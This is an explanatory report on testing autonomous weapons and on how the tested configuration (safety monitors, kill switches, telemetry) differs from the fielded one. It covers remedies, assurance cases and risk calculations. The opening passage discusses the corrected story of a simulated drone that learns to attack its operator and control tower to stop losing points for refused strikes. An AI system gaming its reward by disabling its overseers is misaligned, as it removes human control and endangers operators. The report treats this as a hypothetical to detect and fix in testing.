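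The story is not evidence of anything a drone has done. The correction came within about a day of the first newspaper reports, but the story had already spread around the world. Wood (2023) notes in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that some critics of autonomous weapons kept using it to argue for new international law after the correction.

Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and it makes sense as a thought experiment. If the drone loses points for each refusal and the simulation lets it prevent refusals, a learning method that seeks the most points may learn to prevent them. The drone would need no concept of a test or an operator. Wood argues that if a real simulation had produced this result, it would have been a reason to fix the drone before anyone used it, because tests are meant to find such behaviour. Developers could look for it fairly easily by making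 the operator and the tower possible targets in a simulation and checking what the drone attacks after a refusal.

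## How can the tested weapon be made more like the fielded one?

A programme can narrow the configuration gap by leaving the safety equipment on the weapon that users receive, or by taking more of it off the weapon that goes to the range. Every method has drawbacks, and some remove one difference but introduce another.

### Keep the safety equipment on the weapon

Engineers can make the monitor and the stop command permanent parts of the weapon, so that the range tests what users will get.

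American space rockets are the best model. They need an autonomous termination system on working flights as much as on test flights, so it stays in place after testing, and every launch adds to the system's record.

Space rockets are an imperfect comparison for weapons because nobody is trying to make a rocket destroy itself. A weapon that can be stopped by radio carries a receiver that an enemy can attack. Encryption makes it hard to send a false command, but an enemy who jams the signal could set off the fail-safe and bring the weapon down.

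An autonomous termination system needs no command link, but it usually relies on satellite navigation. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a unit for missile tests whose rules included ending the flight after a prolonged loss of GPS. That rule is sensible on a test range, but in a war an enemy could bring the weapon down by jamming GPS. The fielded weapon would therefore need different rules, so it would differ from the tested one in its rules file instead of its hardware. This is still an improvement, because engineers can check a file on the bench.

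The same unit could also disable itself after crossing a preset line, called a gate. A fielded weapon might use a gate to protect friendly troops near the launch point, then fly on without a termination system. A range officer probably wouldn't allow that in a test, so the part of the flight beyond the gate would still not be tested realistically.

Permanent equipment adds weight to a weapon that would otherwise carry no termination system. Agte and colleagues report significant savings in size, weight and power from combining functions in the new unit, but these savings are relative to older test kits, and they give no figures.

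Keeping the termination system in the fielded weapon also adds a new way to fail. Suppose the system wrongly destroys one good weapon in every 500 launches and correctly stops a dangerous one in every 1,000. Over 10,000 launches, it would destroy 20 good weapons and stop 10 dangerous ones. A commander might accept that when firing near a town but not when firing at a warship in open sea. A software monitor is easier to keep than an explosive charge because it weighs almost nothing and needs no radio.

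There is little precedent for fielding test equipment. D'Amico told Barton about an artillery fuze that used test sensors to reduce the shell's range error in combat, and called it "perhaps a unique occurrence".

### What Senate bill S. 4697 would require

The Department of Defense's AI principles, adopted in 2020, already call for a way to deactivate a deployed system. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 8 June 2026 that would turn this into detailed design requirements. The bill, S. 4697, is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. For AI-enabled autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it would require that:

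- the weapon attacks only within a set time, area and group of targets, and breaks off for human review if it can't;
- trained operators have clear procedures to activate, terminate and disable all its functions;
- an uncrewed weapon that loses communications does not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected;
- the weapon keeps records of its targeting data, its decision logic and its operators' actions.

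These rules would make the fielded weapon more like the tested one. It would have limits in the field as well as on the test range, and it would keep its recorder. The rule on lost communications would go furthest, because testers seldom see a weapon search for targets without communications, and the bill would prohibit it from doing so in the field. That would also remove much of an autonomous weapon's advantage under jamming.

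The bill would not replace a range's own kill switch. A weapon could "terminate the engagement" by holding its fire while continuing to fly, and the design requirements don't call for a separate receiver or power supply.

Under the bill, a variant of an approved weapon would need a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets were materially different. Changes made after initial operational testing would need new testing to confirm that they hadn't weakened critical safety features. Removing a test-only monitor should count as such a change, but the bill's testing section doesn't mention equipment used only for testing.

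### Isolate what has to come off

Equipment that the programme will remove before fielding should affect the weapon as little as possible. The least intrusive arrangement gives the equipment its own processor and batteries, and lets it read the weapon's data through a one-way tap, which carries data out of the weapon's computer but not back in. A recorder connected this way can't delay a steering command, so removing it should not change the software's timing.

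A safety monitor can't only receive data, because it has to be able to overrule the software. Engineers can still keep it on its own processor and let it intervene at only one point, such as a switch in front of the autopilot. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones in which the safety software ran independently of the autopilot, which engineers had not assured to the same standard. The safety software could carry out an emergency plan automatically or leave it to the pilot.

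The Department of Defense recommends a narrower method, code isolation, in chapter 5.2.6 of its guidebook on autonomous systems. Developers separate critical software from the rest and use different development environments for each, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. The department recommends this mainly for speed, because changes to noncritical code then need only limited testing. The chapter is about software and doesn't discuss separate processors, power supplies or one-way taps. It says code isolation takes more time and money at the start and requires an open, modular design.

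Code isolation could justify removing a recorder without repeating every test, but only if the recorder doesn't affect critical software in other ways. Two programs that share no code may still compete for memory or processor time. The justification also depends on which software the developers classify as noncritical. The department gives flight control and authentication as examples of critical software. A weapons programme should add target selection, since an error there can kill the wrong people even when the weapon flies correctly.

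Small drones are the hardest to fit with safety equipment. In *Test Risk Management*, a talk to test pilots, Roberts, a Navy specialist in uncrewed aircraft, said that larger drones carry an independent termination system with a separate link. Smaller ones typically lack the room, so testers rely on a termination function in the ordinary data link. Roberts mentioned a two-pound, hand-launched drone and a 135-pound one. A half-pound safety kit would add 25 percent to the weight of the first and 0.4 percent to that of the second.

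Isolation does nothing about masking. A monitor still replaces bad commands, whichever processor it runs on.

### Fly two versions

Engineers can also build two versions of the weapon, one with many instruments and one that is nearly unmodified. The instrumented version helps them explain what happened in a test, while the other shows whether the weapon works without the instruments.

US nuclear weapon tests have long used this method. In a flight test, a joint test assembly replaces the nuclear explosive, so the weapon can't produce a nuclear yield. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, uses two types. According to its *Joint Test Assembly Flight Tests* (2022), instrumented assemblies carry telemetry to collect performance data, while high-fidelity assemblies confirm that the weapon works as intended.

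The rest of the test stays close to real use. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, reports that test teams take about three weapons of each type from the stockpile and fly the whole system on a realistic mission. NNSA's *Joint Test Assembly Flight Tests* (2018) says the military supplies operational hardware, people and procedures as far as possible "within safety constraints". Mobility Engineering's *F-35 Proves Nuke Drop Performance in Stockpile Flight Testing* reports that in one series of drops from F-35 fighters, engineers brought a test assembly to a chosen temperature before the flight.

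High-fidelity assemblies can contain the main charge of conventional high explosive. Pantex, the plant that builds the assemblies, says the high-fidelity ones are destroyed on impact, while its staff take some other types apart after the flight to examine them.

Neither version contains the nuclear explosive, so testing them would miss any fault that depended on it. The missile may also carry range equipment. For example, NNSA reported a Minuteman flight with an instrumented assembly that was also the first to use a new command destruct system. Tests of an autonomous weapon would be similarly limited if the range required a termination system in both versions, but the second version could still do without the safety monitor, the telemetry and the test build.

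Also testing the weapon without the instruments requires more weapons and more flights. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that it took 30 flight tests to qualify one type of bomb, the B61-12. A small number of flights can also easily miss a fault. If a fault appears in one in five flights without the instruments, three such flights have a 51 percent chance of missing it (0.8³). Fourteen flights would reduce that to about 4 percent.

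If the bare version fails, engineers may not be able to tell why, because it sends back so little data. Cameras and radar on the ground can show where it went, but not what its software had identified as the target. One solution is to make the instruments so small that the two versions are nearly the same. Engineers at Sandia were designing such a kit for the W87 warhead, according to Sandia Lab News' *Compact 'enhanced fidelity instrumentation' will boost confidence level of weapons flight tests*.

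### Remove the restrictions in steps

A team that wouldn't dare fly the unrestricted weapon on the first day might reasonably do so after a hundred good flights. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly computer-generated test elements and adding simulators and real equipment as the system matures. A programme could continue the sequence on the range:

1. Fly with the monitor on, narrow boundaries and simulated targets.
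2. Leave the monitor running but disconnect its override, so that it only records when it would have stepped in.
3. Widen the boundaries and add real targets, with inert warheads.
4. Take out the monitor, load the fielded software and repeat some of the earlier flights.
5. Fire a few weapons in the full fielded configuration, with live warheads.

Disconnecting the override is probably the most useful step, because it exposes the decisions that the monitor had been masking. The range still has a kill switch for emergencies.

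The team should decide beforehand how much evidence it needs to move on. If the disconnected monitor would not have intervened on any of 149 flights, the team can be 95 percent confident that it would be needed on fewer than one flight in 50. The last stage provides much weaker evidence, since ten successful shots rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates above about 26 percent. The shots are still worth firing because they can reveal gross mistakes, such as a missing connection or the kind of wrong software load that spoiled the first Golden Horde flight.

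Removing restrictions one at a time lets the team know which removal caused a change in behaviour. But White and Tilney warned that some faults appear only when several conditions are present at once, so the final shots have to combine all the conditions.

Range officers may refuse to give up the kill switch even at the end of testing. The team can sometimes satisfy them by choosing a site that would contain the weapon. For a small drone that might escape, Roberts suggested a desert surrounded by mountains, which the drone would eventually hit. The team can also limit how far the drone flies by giving it less fuel. At 50 metres per second, a drone with five minutes of fuel can't go much further than 15 kilometres. The smaller fuel load also makes it lighter than the fielded weapon, but engineers can correct much of that difference with ballast.

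The sequence takes time, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to stop early. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before fielding is often impossible and that many serious failures are very rare, so it recommends continued monitoring and testing afterwards. That is sensible for rare faults, but it does not justify waiting until the weapon is fielded to remove the last restrictions, because soldiers and civilians would then be the first people exposed to the unrestricted version.

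### Risk the hardware where nobody is exposed

Some test restrictions protect the vehicle more than they protect people. If nobody is on board or below, a safety officer could let a misbehaving drone keep flying until it recovers or crashes, so the testers would see how the flight ended.

*Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to fit AI-enabled and autonomous systems and so make testing more efficient. Losing a large uncrewed system may be costly, the report argues, but the risk to human life is different from that of a crewed one.

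Navy testers already think partly in these terms. Roberts said that losing an aircraft during a test may be acceptable, depending on its size and cost, and that teams calculate the probability of loss beforehand. But range officers argue for caution, Roberts said, because removing the pilot shifts the risk to people on the ground, and the aircraft can still collide with another one. Roberts would hold a drone over Los Angeles to the same standard as an airliner, but perhaps not a drone over the middle of the ocean.

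The risk to people depends heavily on where the test takes place. A common calculation puts the expected number of casualties per flight at roughly *p* × *A* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the vehicle comes down outside its safe area, *A* is the area in which it would hurt anyone present, and *D* is the number of people per unit of area. Suppose *p* is 1 in 50 and *A* is 100 square metres. Over desert with one person per 10 square kilometres, the expected number is 0.2 casualties per million flights. Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it is 4,000. The main American launch ranges allowed 30 per million in 2000.

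The formula assumes that the vehicle falls without regard to where people are. That is reasonable for a broken rocket but not for an autonomous weapon, which searches for vehicles and may mistake a family car for a target. A few people in a large desert could be in much more danger than calculated. This is a strong reason to keep the kill switch on an armed weapon even over nearly empty land, and to relax the rules first for unarmed flights.

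Uncrewed aircraft also surprise the people who program them. Roberts described drones that abandoned a landing on a ship and then turned towards it, which had never happened in simulations, because the programmer had programmed them to head for the closest waypoint. A range officer would be right to question a claim that a new drone is harmless because it has no pilot, since it could still injure people on the deck.

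The losses can also be expensive. The 1999 Global Hawk crash destroyed the programme's only complete set of sensors, so a cheap drone is a much better candidate for this remedy than a prototype. On balance, the CNAS proposal is good for cheap, unarmed vehicles over ground that really is empty.

### Put the software on another aircraft

A surrogate platform is a vehicle that stands in for the weapon during a test. Testers load the autonomy software onto an aircraft they already understand, with instruments and safety systems they have used before. In chapter 5.3.3 of its guidebook, the Department of Defense suggests moving from computer models to small drones such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a complex aircraft such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational vehicle. Even an inexpensive foam hobby aircraft can supply the software with real flight data.

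The US Navy used its own target drones this way on 5 August 2025. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) reports that the company Shield AI flew two of the drones off California, one with software that turns mission commands into flight controls and the other with further autonomous behaviours. ASDNews (2026) published a description of the drone as a "surrogate autonomy research platform" whose results may inform the Navy's plans for uncrewed combat aircraft.

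Testers can also fly safety equipment on a surrogate. On 13 September 2025, Agte and colleagues flew their missile termination unit on a crewed NASA aircraft and deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The unit issued the correct termination commands and the aircraft kept flying, whereas on a missile the first command would have ended the test. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

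The surrogate aircraft made the test more realistic by running the real unit with the same kinds of data it would receive on a missile. It also introduced differences, because an aircraft doesn't accelerate, vibrate or manoeuvre like a missile, and the researchers acknowledge that they mounted the unit differently. The flight was therefore good evidence that the unit's logic worked, but not that the unit could survive a launch.

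The difference in flight matters even more for software that steers. The radius of a turn is *v*²/*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is sideways acceleration. With a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, a surrogate flying at 50 metres per second has a turn radius of 125 metres, and a weapon flying at 250 metres per second has one of 3,125 metres. If the software begins to turn 500 metres from a boundary, the surrogate would stay inside it but the weapon would cross it. The department lists this loss of fidelity among the method's drawbacks, so surrogate flights belong early in a programme, when a mistake costs little and the real weapon may not yet exist.

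### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Added equipment | Decisions masked by a monitor | Runs stopped early | Altered timing | Range limits and simulated targets | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety equipment on the weapon | Removes the difference | Removes the difference if the settings match | Still hides how the run would have ended | Removes the difference | No effect | Weight, false stops, a link or GPS receiver to attack |
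| Isolate test equipment | Still on board | No effect | No effect | Removes most of it | No effect | Space, power and early design work |
| Fly two versions | Reduces it on the bare version | Removes them on the bare version | No effect if both can be terminated | Removes it on the bare version | No effect | More weapons, and failures that are hard to explain |
| Remove restrictions in steps | Removes it on the last shots | Exposes them once the override is off | Reduces them | Removes it on the last shots | Reduces them | Time, and very few final shots |
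| Accept more risk to hardware | May reduce it | May reduce them | Reduces them | Little effect | May widen boundaries | Lost vehicles and some danger on the ground |
| Use a surrogate | Replaces the whole vehicle | Depends on the safety system used | Reduces them for some equipment tests | Depends on the computer used | Little effect | Different flight behaviour |

The choice of method depends partly on how far the design has progressed. Engineers can reserve space for a permanent monitor or a separate processor during design, but adding either to a finished missile may be impractical. A programme that starts late will have to rely more on paired versions and stepwise removal, which require firing many weapons.

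None of these remedies would show how a live weapon behaves among civilians. S. 4697 would require testing with "realistic civilian presence", including how civilians act and react. No range could responsibly test a live warhead around real people, so testers would have to use substitutes.

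## How do engineers argue from the tested weapon to the fielded one?

Even a programme that uses every practical remedy will field a weapon that differs somewhat from the one it tested. Its engineers then have to argue that the remaining differences matter little or not at all. They can set this out as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

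An assurance case starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could prove it wrong. Under the claim, engineers list their reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason, and the defeaters, which are facts that would make a reason fail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that some recent methods make defeaters an explicit part of the argument.

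### An invented loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose one weighs 12 kilograms, flies at 40 metres per second and chooses targets by hand-written rules. Its operator draws a box on a map, and a lock in the fuze keeps the warhead from exploding outside that box.

In the test version, a termination unit and a telemetry transmitter replace the 2-kilogram warhead. The software is a logging build, which a safety monitor can override. The team flies this version 300 times, each time with a "bystander" in the box, usually an empty civilian truck. The munition never attacks a bystander, but the monitor overrides the software on nine flights.

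The programme wants to claim that in daylight, over open country, the fielded munition will attack a bystander on no more than 4 flights in 1,000. The team lists every difference it can find:

| Difference | How it could change behaviour | Evidence | What would defeat the claim | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kit replaces the warhead | Moves the centre of gravity | Weighing and wind-tunnel tests | A shift outside the range the tunnel tests covered | Slightly different final dive |
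| Added transmitter and receiver | Interfere with GPS or the target sensor | Bench runs with the radios on and off | A change in position or detections | Interference only at unusual angles in flight |
| Fuze is missing | Software never gets an "armed" reply, so the code that follows never runs | Bench runs with a real fuze and no explosive | A wrong command after the reply | Faults that need a real fuze and real flight together |
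| Monitor | Replaces dangerous commands | Log of requested commands; replay of nine flights | A replay that ends in an attack on a bystander | Errors in the replay |
| Logging build | Delays commands or changes their order | Both builds run on the same recordings | A different target or a missed deadline | Timing faults that the recordings don't trigger |
| Termination signal always present | Munition never flies wholly out of contact | Bench runs without any signal | A different choice after contact is lost | Long flights out of contact |
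| Parked bystanders | Nobody runs, hides or drives off | Simulation with moving people and vehicles | An attack on a moving bystander | Behaviour that nobody thought to simulate |

Each row is an exception in White and Tilney's sense, a specific difference between the test and the mission. The missing fuze is the easiest to overlook, because engineers tend to remember what they added to a weapon and forget what they took out. They should therefore compare the parts lists and software builds of the tested and fielded weapons line by line.

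If the evidence for a row is weak, the programme can narrow the claim, for example to flights in radio contact, but its users would then have to accept the same limit. A few flights of a nearly bare version of the weapon, like those in nuclear weapon testing, would strengthen the evidence for several rows at once.

### Why experts disagree about similarity

Every row depends partly on a judgement that two things are alike in the ways that matter. No two flights are alike in every way, and engineers can't determine from test data alone which differences they can ignore. They also need physics and experience, so well-informed people can disagree about the same flights.

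The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied such disagreements in *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance. In a 1962 test called Frigate Bird, an American submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead. A treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere the following year, so engineers could not repeat the test with other missiles. They had to combine the results of missile flights without nuclear explosives and separate warhead tests. Senator Barry Goldwater and General Curtis LeMay, who both favoured bombers, doubted that the missiles would work.

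Experts also disputed the missiles' accuracy. The usual measure is the radius of a circle that would contain half the warheads. If engineers centre that circle on the average point of impact, the figure leaves out bias, an error that moves every warhead in the same direction. Ten warheads could land within 100 metres of each other and all miss the target by 500 metres. American test missiles flew across the Pacific to Kwajalein, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics argued in the early 1980s that the Arctic route could add a bias that no Pacific flight would reveal.

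MacKenzie argued that the accuracy figures depended on instruments, models and assumptions as well as on where the warheads landed. A critic could question any of these, but MacKenzie didn't conclude that the figures were fictitious.

MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough". The people who produce the test results know the weaknesses in those results and are fairly uncertain about them. People committed to the weapon who did not do the measuring are more confident, and critics outside the programme are the most doubtful. If the pattern holds for the loitering munition, its programme manager will be more confident than the engineers who built the test kit. A reviewer should therefore speak to the engineers directly.

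Missile defence has produced similar arguments. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, applies MacKenzie's idea to the American interceptors whose early targets carried radio beacons. The Pentagon's test director told Congress in 2000 that the tests contained artificialities, some of which came from range safety. Supporters wanted to deploy the interceptors early, partly so that engineers could learn from a working system. According to Spinardi, deployment hindered that learning because the flights had to reassure politicians and the public, so after several failures the agency in charge moved to less demanding tests.

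More testing may not end such a dispute. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, found that doubts about missile defence had lasted more than half a century. Each flight test cost about $100 million, and nobody had used the system against a nuclear attack.

Civilian engineers make the same kind of judgement with less controversy. LSE's *Epistemological Chicken* describes how jet engine makers show that a new design can survive a bird strike. They mount the engine on an outdoor stand and run it at the power used for climbing. Somebody then has to judge that the difference between the stand and an aircraft is unimportant.

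When a critic says the tested weapon differs too much from the fielded one, the most useful response is to ask how the difference could change the weapon's behavior. The munition's engineers can't do much with the complaint that their flights were artificial, but if a critic suggests that an "armed" reply from the fuze might change the final dive, the engineers can connect a fuze on the bench and check.

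### Comparing the two builds

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. An equivalence test checks whether two versions differ by less than an agreed margin. The munition's engineers need both because they are about to replace the logging build with the fielded one.

Engineers must set the margin before they see the results. Suppose they fly each build ten times, and the average miss distances are 2.1 and 2.3 metres. If individual flights vary with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the 95 percent range for the true difference runs from about −1.7 to +2.1 metres. The engineers have found no significant difference, but they haven't shown that the builds are equivalent to within 1 metre. With 100 flights of each build and the same averages, the range would shrink to about −0.4 to +0.8 metres, which is within the 1-metre margin.

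Bench comparisons are much cheaper. If both builds choose the same target in 10,000 independent recordings, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the builds would choose different targets in fewer than 3 in 10,000 recordings of that kind. But a recording doesn't change with the software's actions. If the fielded build turns half a second earlier, its camera should see a different scene from then on, but the recording will still show the old one. The engineers should therefore also run both builds in a simulator, where each turn changes what the camera sees.

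Regression tests also cover only the situations that someone included. A test written for the logging build won't exercise code that runs only after the fuze replies, unless an engineer adds that case.

### Putting a limit on the effect

When engineers can't remove a difference, they can sometimes calculate the largest effect it could have. This is called bounding analysis, and it works best on physical differences. The test kit weighs the same as the warhead, but suppose its centre of gravity is 6 centimetres further back. The kit makes up a sixth of the munition's weight, so the munition's centre of gravity moves back by 1 centimetre. If wind-tunnel tests show that the munition flies properly with a shift of up to 2.5 centimetres, the engineers don't need another flight to test the effect of this one.

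The effects of software delays are harder to bound. Logging can delay a steering command by up to 3 milliseconds, in which the munition travels 12 centimetres, so the direct effect on its position is limited. But the same delay can reverse the order of two operations in the software, and the munition might then choose a target hundreds of metres away.

Engineers who can't bound the fielded munition's behaviour may still be able to bound the harm it does. Suppose surveys of the intended area show that a bystander is inside the operator's box on at most one flight in ten. Because the fuze lock prevents explosions outside the box, the munition would harm bystanders on at most one flight in ten, even if it attacked every bystander it found.

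This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the targeting software. It fails if the lock fails or if operators draw their boxes around villages, so the programme has to test the lock separately and restrict where operators may draw boxes.

Bounds also leave out effects that nobody considered. Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s, used interceptors with nuclear warheads, and Spinardi reports concern that the warheads' explosions would blind the system's own radars. Engineers who treated the warhead only as a weight in the interceptor's nose would have missed this effect.

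### Replaying the runs that someone interrupted

The outcomes of the nine flights on which the monitor intervened are censored, because nobody saw what the software would have done next. Engineers can estimate those outcomes by restarting each flight in a simulator with the monitor switched off.

Waymo, the driverless car company, published an early worked example. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators who could take over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reconstructed what would have happened if the operators had not done so:

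1. They gave a simulator the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover, and ran the same version of the driving software.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how serious the collision would have been.

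The study counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 were actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real collisions that, in simulation, would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. The total includes one collision from a further 65,000 miles without an operator. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

Replay made the greatest difference to the count of serious events. Eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and a safety record based on actual collisions would have left out five of them, which happened only in simulation.

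Waymo assessed its own cars with its own models of human behaviour. For simplicity, each model gave a single reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary. In one replay, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night. Waymo's car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour because the researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired and wouldn't react. An alert driver might have avoided the collision. Schwall and colleagues describe such replays as "informative, but not definitive".

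Later researchers have applied replay to safety monitors. Terrosi and colleagues, cited by Salako and Muhammad, recorded simulated runs and replayed them with a monitor switched on to see which accidents it changed or prevented. Salako and Muhammad set out a way to score every decision a monitor makes. If the monitor allows a command, engineers can usually observe whether the result was safe. If it intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad's calculations treat these reconstructions as correct, so the uncertainty that Waymo acknowledged remains.

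Replaying the munition's flights would be harder than replaying Waymo's. Waymo needed to simulate only a few seconds after each takeover, but a munition might circle for another 20 minutes, giving small errors time to grow. The munition's camera also recorded the wrong piece of ground after the monitor turned it away, so the simulator would have to generate the missing images.

The team can check its simulator by cutting the recording of an uninterrupted flight at a random point, simulating the rest and comparing the result with what really happened. Good agreement would be reassuring, but those are the flights on which the software issued no dangerous commands. The simulator could be accurate on them and still be wrong about the nine that were interrupted.

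### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose all nine replays end harmlessly. The team can now estimate the risk from the fielded munition using three quantities:

- *p* is the chance of attacking a bystander on one flight if the differences don't matter.
- *x* is the chance that the differences do matter.
- *q* is the highest chance of attacking a bystander if they do.

The total chance is then at most (1 − *x*)*p* + *xq*.

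With no attacks in 300 flights, the rule of three puts *p* at no more than 1 percent for flights with a bystander in the box, at 95 percent confidence. In use, at most one flight in ten has a bystander there, so *p* across all flights is at most 0.1 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the general method, in which engineers sort their tests into classes and weight the results by how often each class should occur in real use. The weighting lets the team put a bystander in every test without exaggerating the danger. But it can't give an estimate for a class that has no tests, such as flights without the monitor.

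The limit on harm gives *q* = 0.1. For *x*, the engineers judge each difference separately. They give the monitor a 0.7 percent chance of mattering, the logging build 0.4 percent, and everything else, including combinations of differences, 0.9 percent. These add up to *x* = 0.02.

The total is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00298, or about 3 flights in 1,000, which is within the programme's limit of 4. But two-thirds of that total comes from doubt about whether the tested and fielded munitions are equivalent, and the rest comes from the test result.

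| Case | *p* | *x* | *q* | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0030 |
| Ten times as many flights, with no attacks | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0021 |
| Half as much doubt about the differences | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |
| Bystanders in the box on 1 flight in 50 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Three of the nine replays were wrong | 0.0026 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
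| No limit on the harm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0210 |
| Even chance that the differences matter | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0505 |

Halving the doubt would reduce the total slightly more than another 2,700 flights would, and a few weeks of bench tests might be enough to halve it. Keeping the munition away from bystanders helps most. If just three replays wrongly ended without an attack, the munition would exceed its limit. The last row uses a 50 percent chance of a critical flaw, as White and Tilney advise, and almost no test record could overcome that much doubt.

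The total of 3 in 1,000 is an average over two possibilities, so it isn't the rate at which the munition will attack bystanders. The differences between the tested and fielded weapons either matter or they don't, and the answer is the same for every munition of that design. Over 10,000 flights, there is a 98 percent chance that the expected number of attacks is no more than about 10, and a 2 percent chance that it is as high as 1,000. A commander might reasonably want to know about the second possibility, which the average doesn't show.

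The weakest number is *x*, because engineers can't measure it by flying the tested munition again. They have to rely on judgement, and people who want the programme to succeed may set it too low. If *x* is 0.04 instead of 0.02, the total rises to about 0.005 and the claim fails.

### What published methods add

Treating *p* = 0.001 as certain is a shortcut, since it is only a 95 percent limit. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, is more careful. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a design goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement and calculates how confident the engineers should be after the tests.

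If the engineers start with confidence *a* that the failure rate is no higher than ε, then after *n* runs without failure, their confidence that it is no higher than a looser limit *b* is at least:

*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the munition's engineers start out 90 percent confident that it attacks no more than 1 bystander in 1,000. They need 83 clean flights to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, and if all 300 flights are clean, they are 99.3 percent confident. Without the earlier belief, they would need 299 clean flights to reach 95 percent.

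That figure applies to the tested munition. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the differences matter, the engineers can guarantee only 97.3 percent confidence in the fielded one. More test flights can't raise the guaranteed confidence above 98 percent.

The closest published work concerns software that changes while it is in use. Salako and Muhammad cite studies that use a vehicle's record of safe operation before a change as evidence of its safety afterwards. One set of results is based on the assumption that the change is an improvement. Engineers could perhaps assume this when they remove a logger that slows the software down, but not when they remove a safety monitor.

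Salako and Muhammad also show that incomplete records can make engineers too confident. They consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. In one case, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once regains confidence after enough clean runs, but a second assessor with the same starting beliefs, who also knows which kind of failure it was, never does. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, so the second assessor has very strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

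The less informed assessor therefore ends up more confident. This result depends on extremely cautious starting beliefs, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. Still, it gives test ranges a good reason to record the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures.

These methods usually treat each run as an independent sample from the conditions of use. Salako and Muhammad admit that this is only approximately true of a vehicle making one decision after another. 300 flights over the same desert range may amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

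### Why learned control weakens the argument

Suppose the developers replace the munition's hand-written targeting rules with a neural network. The wind-tunnel argument still works for the airframe, because the laws of motion limit how much a 1-centimetre shift in weight can affect it. But the shift also changes the camera's angle, which could alter the network's choice of target in ways that no physical law limits.

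Researchers have repeatedly made image classifiers change their answers by altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers can calculate a limit on how much a small change in the input can alter a network's output, but for a large network this limit is often too loose to be useful. If each of ten layers can magnify a difference by up to 3, the whole network could magnify it by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The actual effect is usually far smaller, but engineers have to show that by testing.

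A small change in a score can also cause a large change in behaviour. If the munition attacks when the network's score for "tank" exceeds 0.5, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 makes it attack instead of continuing to search. From then on, it is in a different place and its camera records different images, so the flights of the tested and fielded versions may have little in common.

This weakens all the evidence in the table. The network may respond differently to two flights that look alike to an engineer. The builds' outputs may match on 10,000 recordings and still differ on another that is almost identical to one of them. Replay depends on simulated images, and the network may respond to flaws in them that no person would notice.

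A network that trained with its monitor may depend on it, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' simulated spacecraft did. In that case, 2 percent would be far too low for *x*. If *x* were 30 percent, the total would be about 0.031, nearly eight times the programme's limit.

Engineers can check that the fielded network is identical to the tested one, down to the last number. They can also leave the monitor on the fielded munition, which removes the largest source of doubt. The fuze lock is especially valuable because it limits the harm even if the network behaves inconsistently.

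### Who accepts what remains

No single American official accepts all the risk from the configuration gap. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but only more senior acquisition officials can accept larger ones. The range commander is responsible for safety during the test but not for how the weapon behaves in a war. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons may also require senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded.

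DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves operational test plans for the programmes it oversees and tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the testing was adequate, but it doesn't accept these risks on anyone's behalf. Its oversight is an important outside check on a programme's judgement that the munition it tested represents the one it will field, because the programme manager also has a schedule and a budget to meet.

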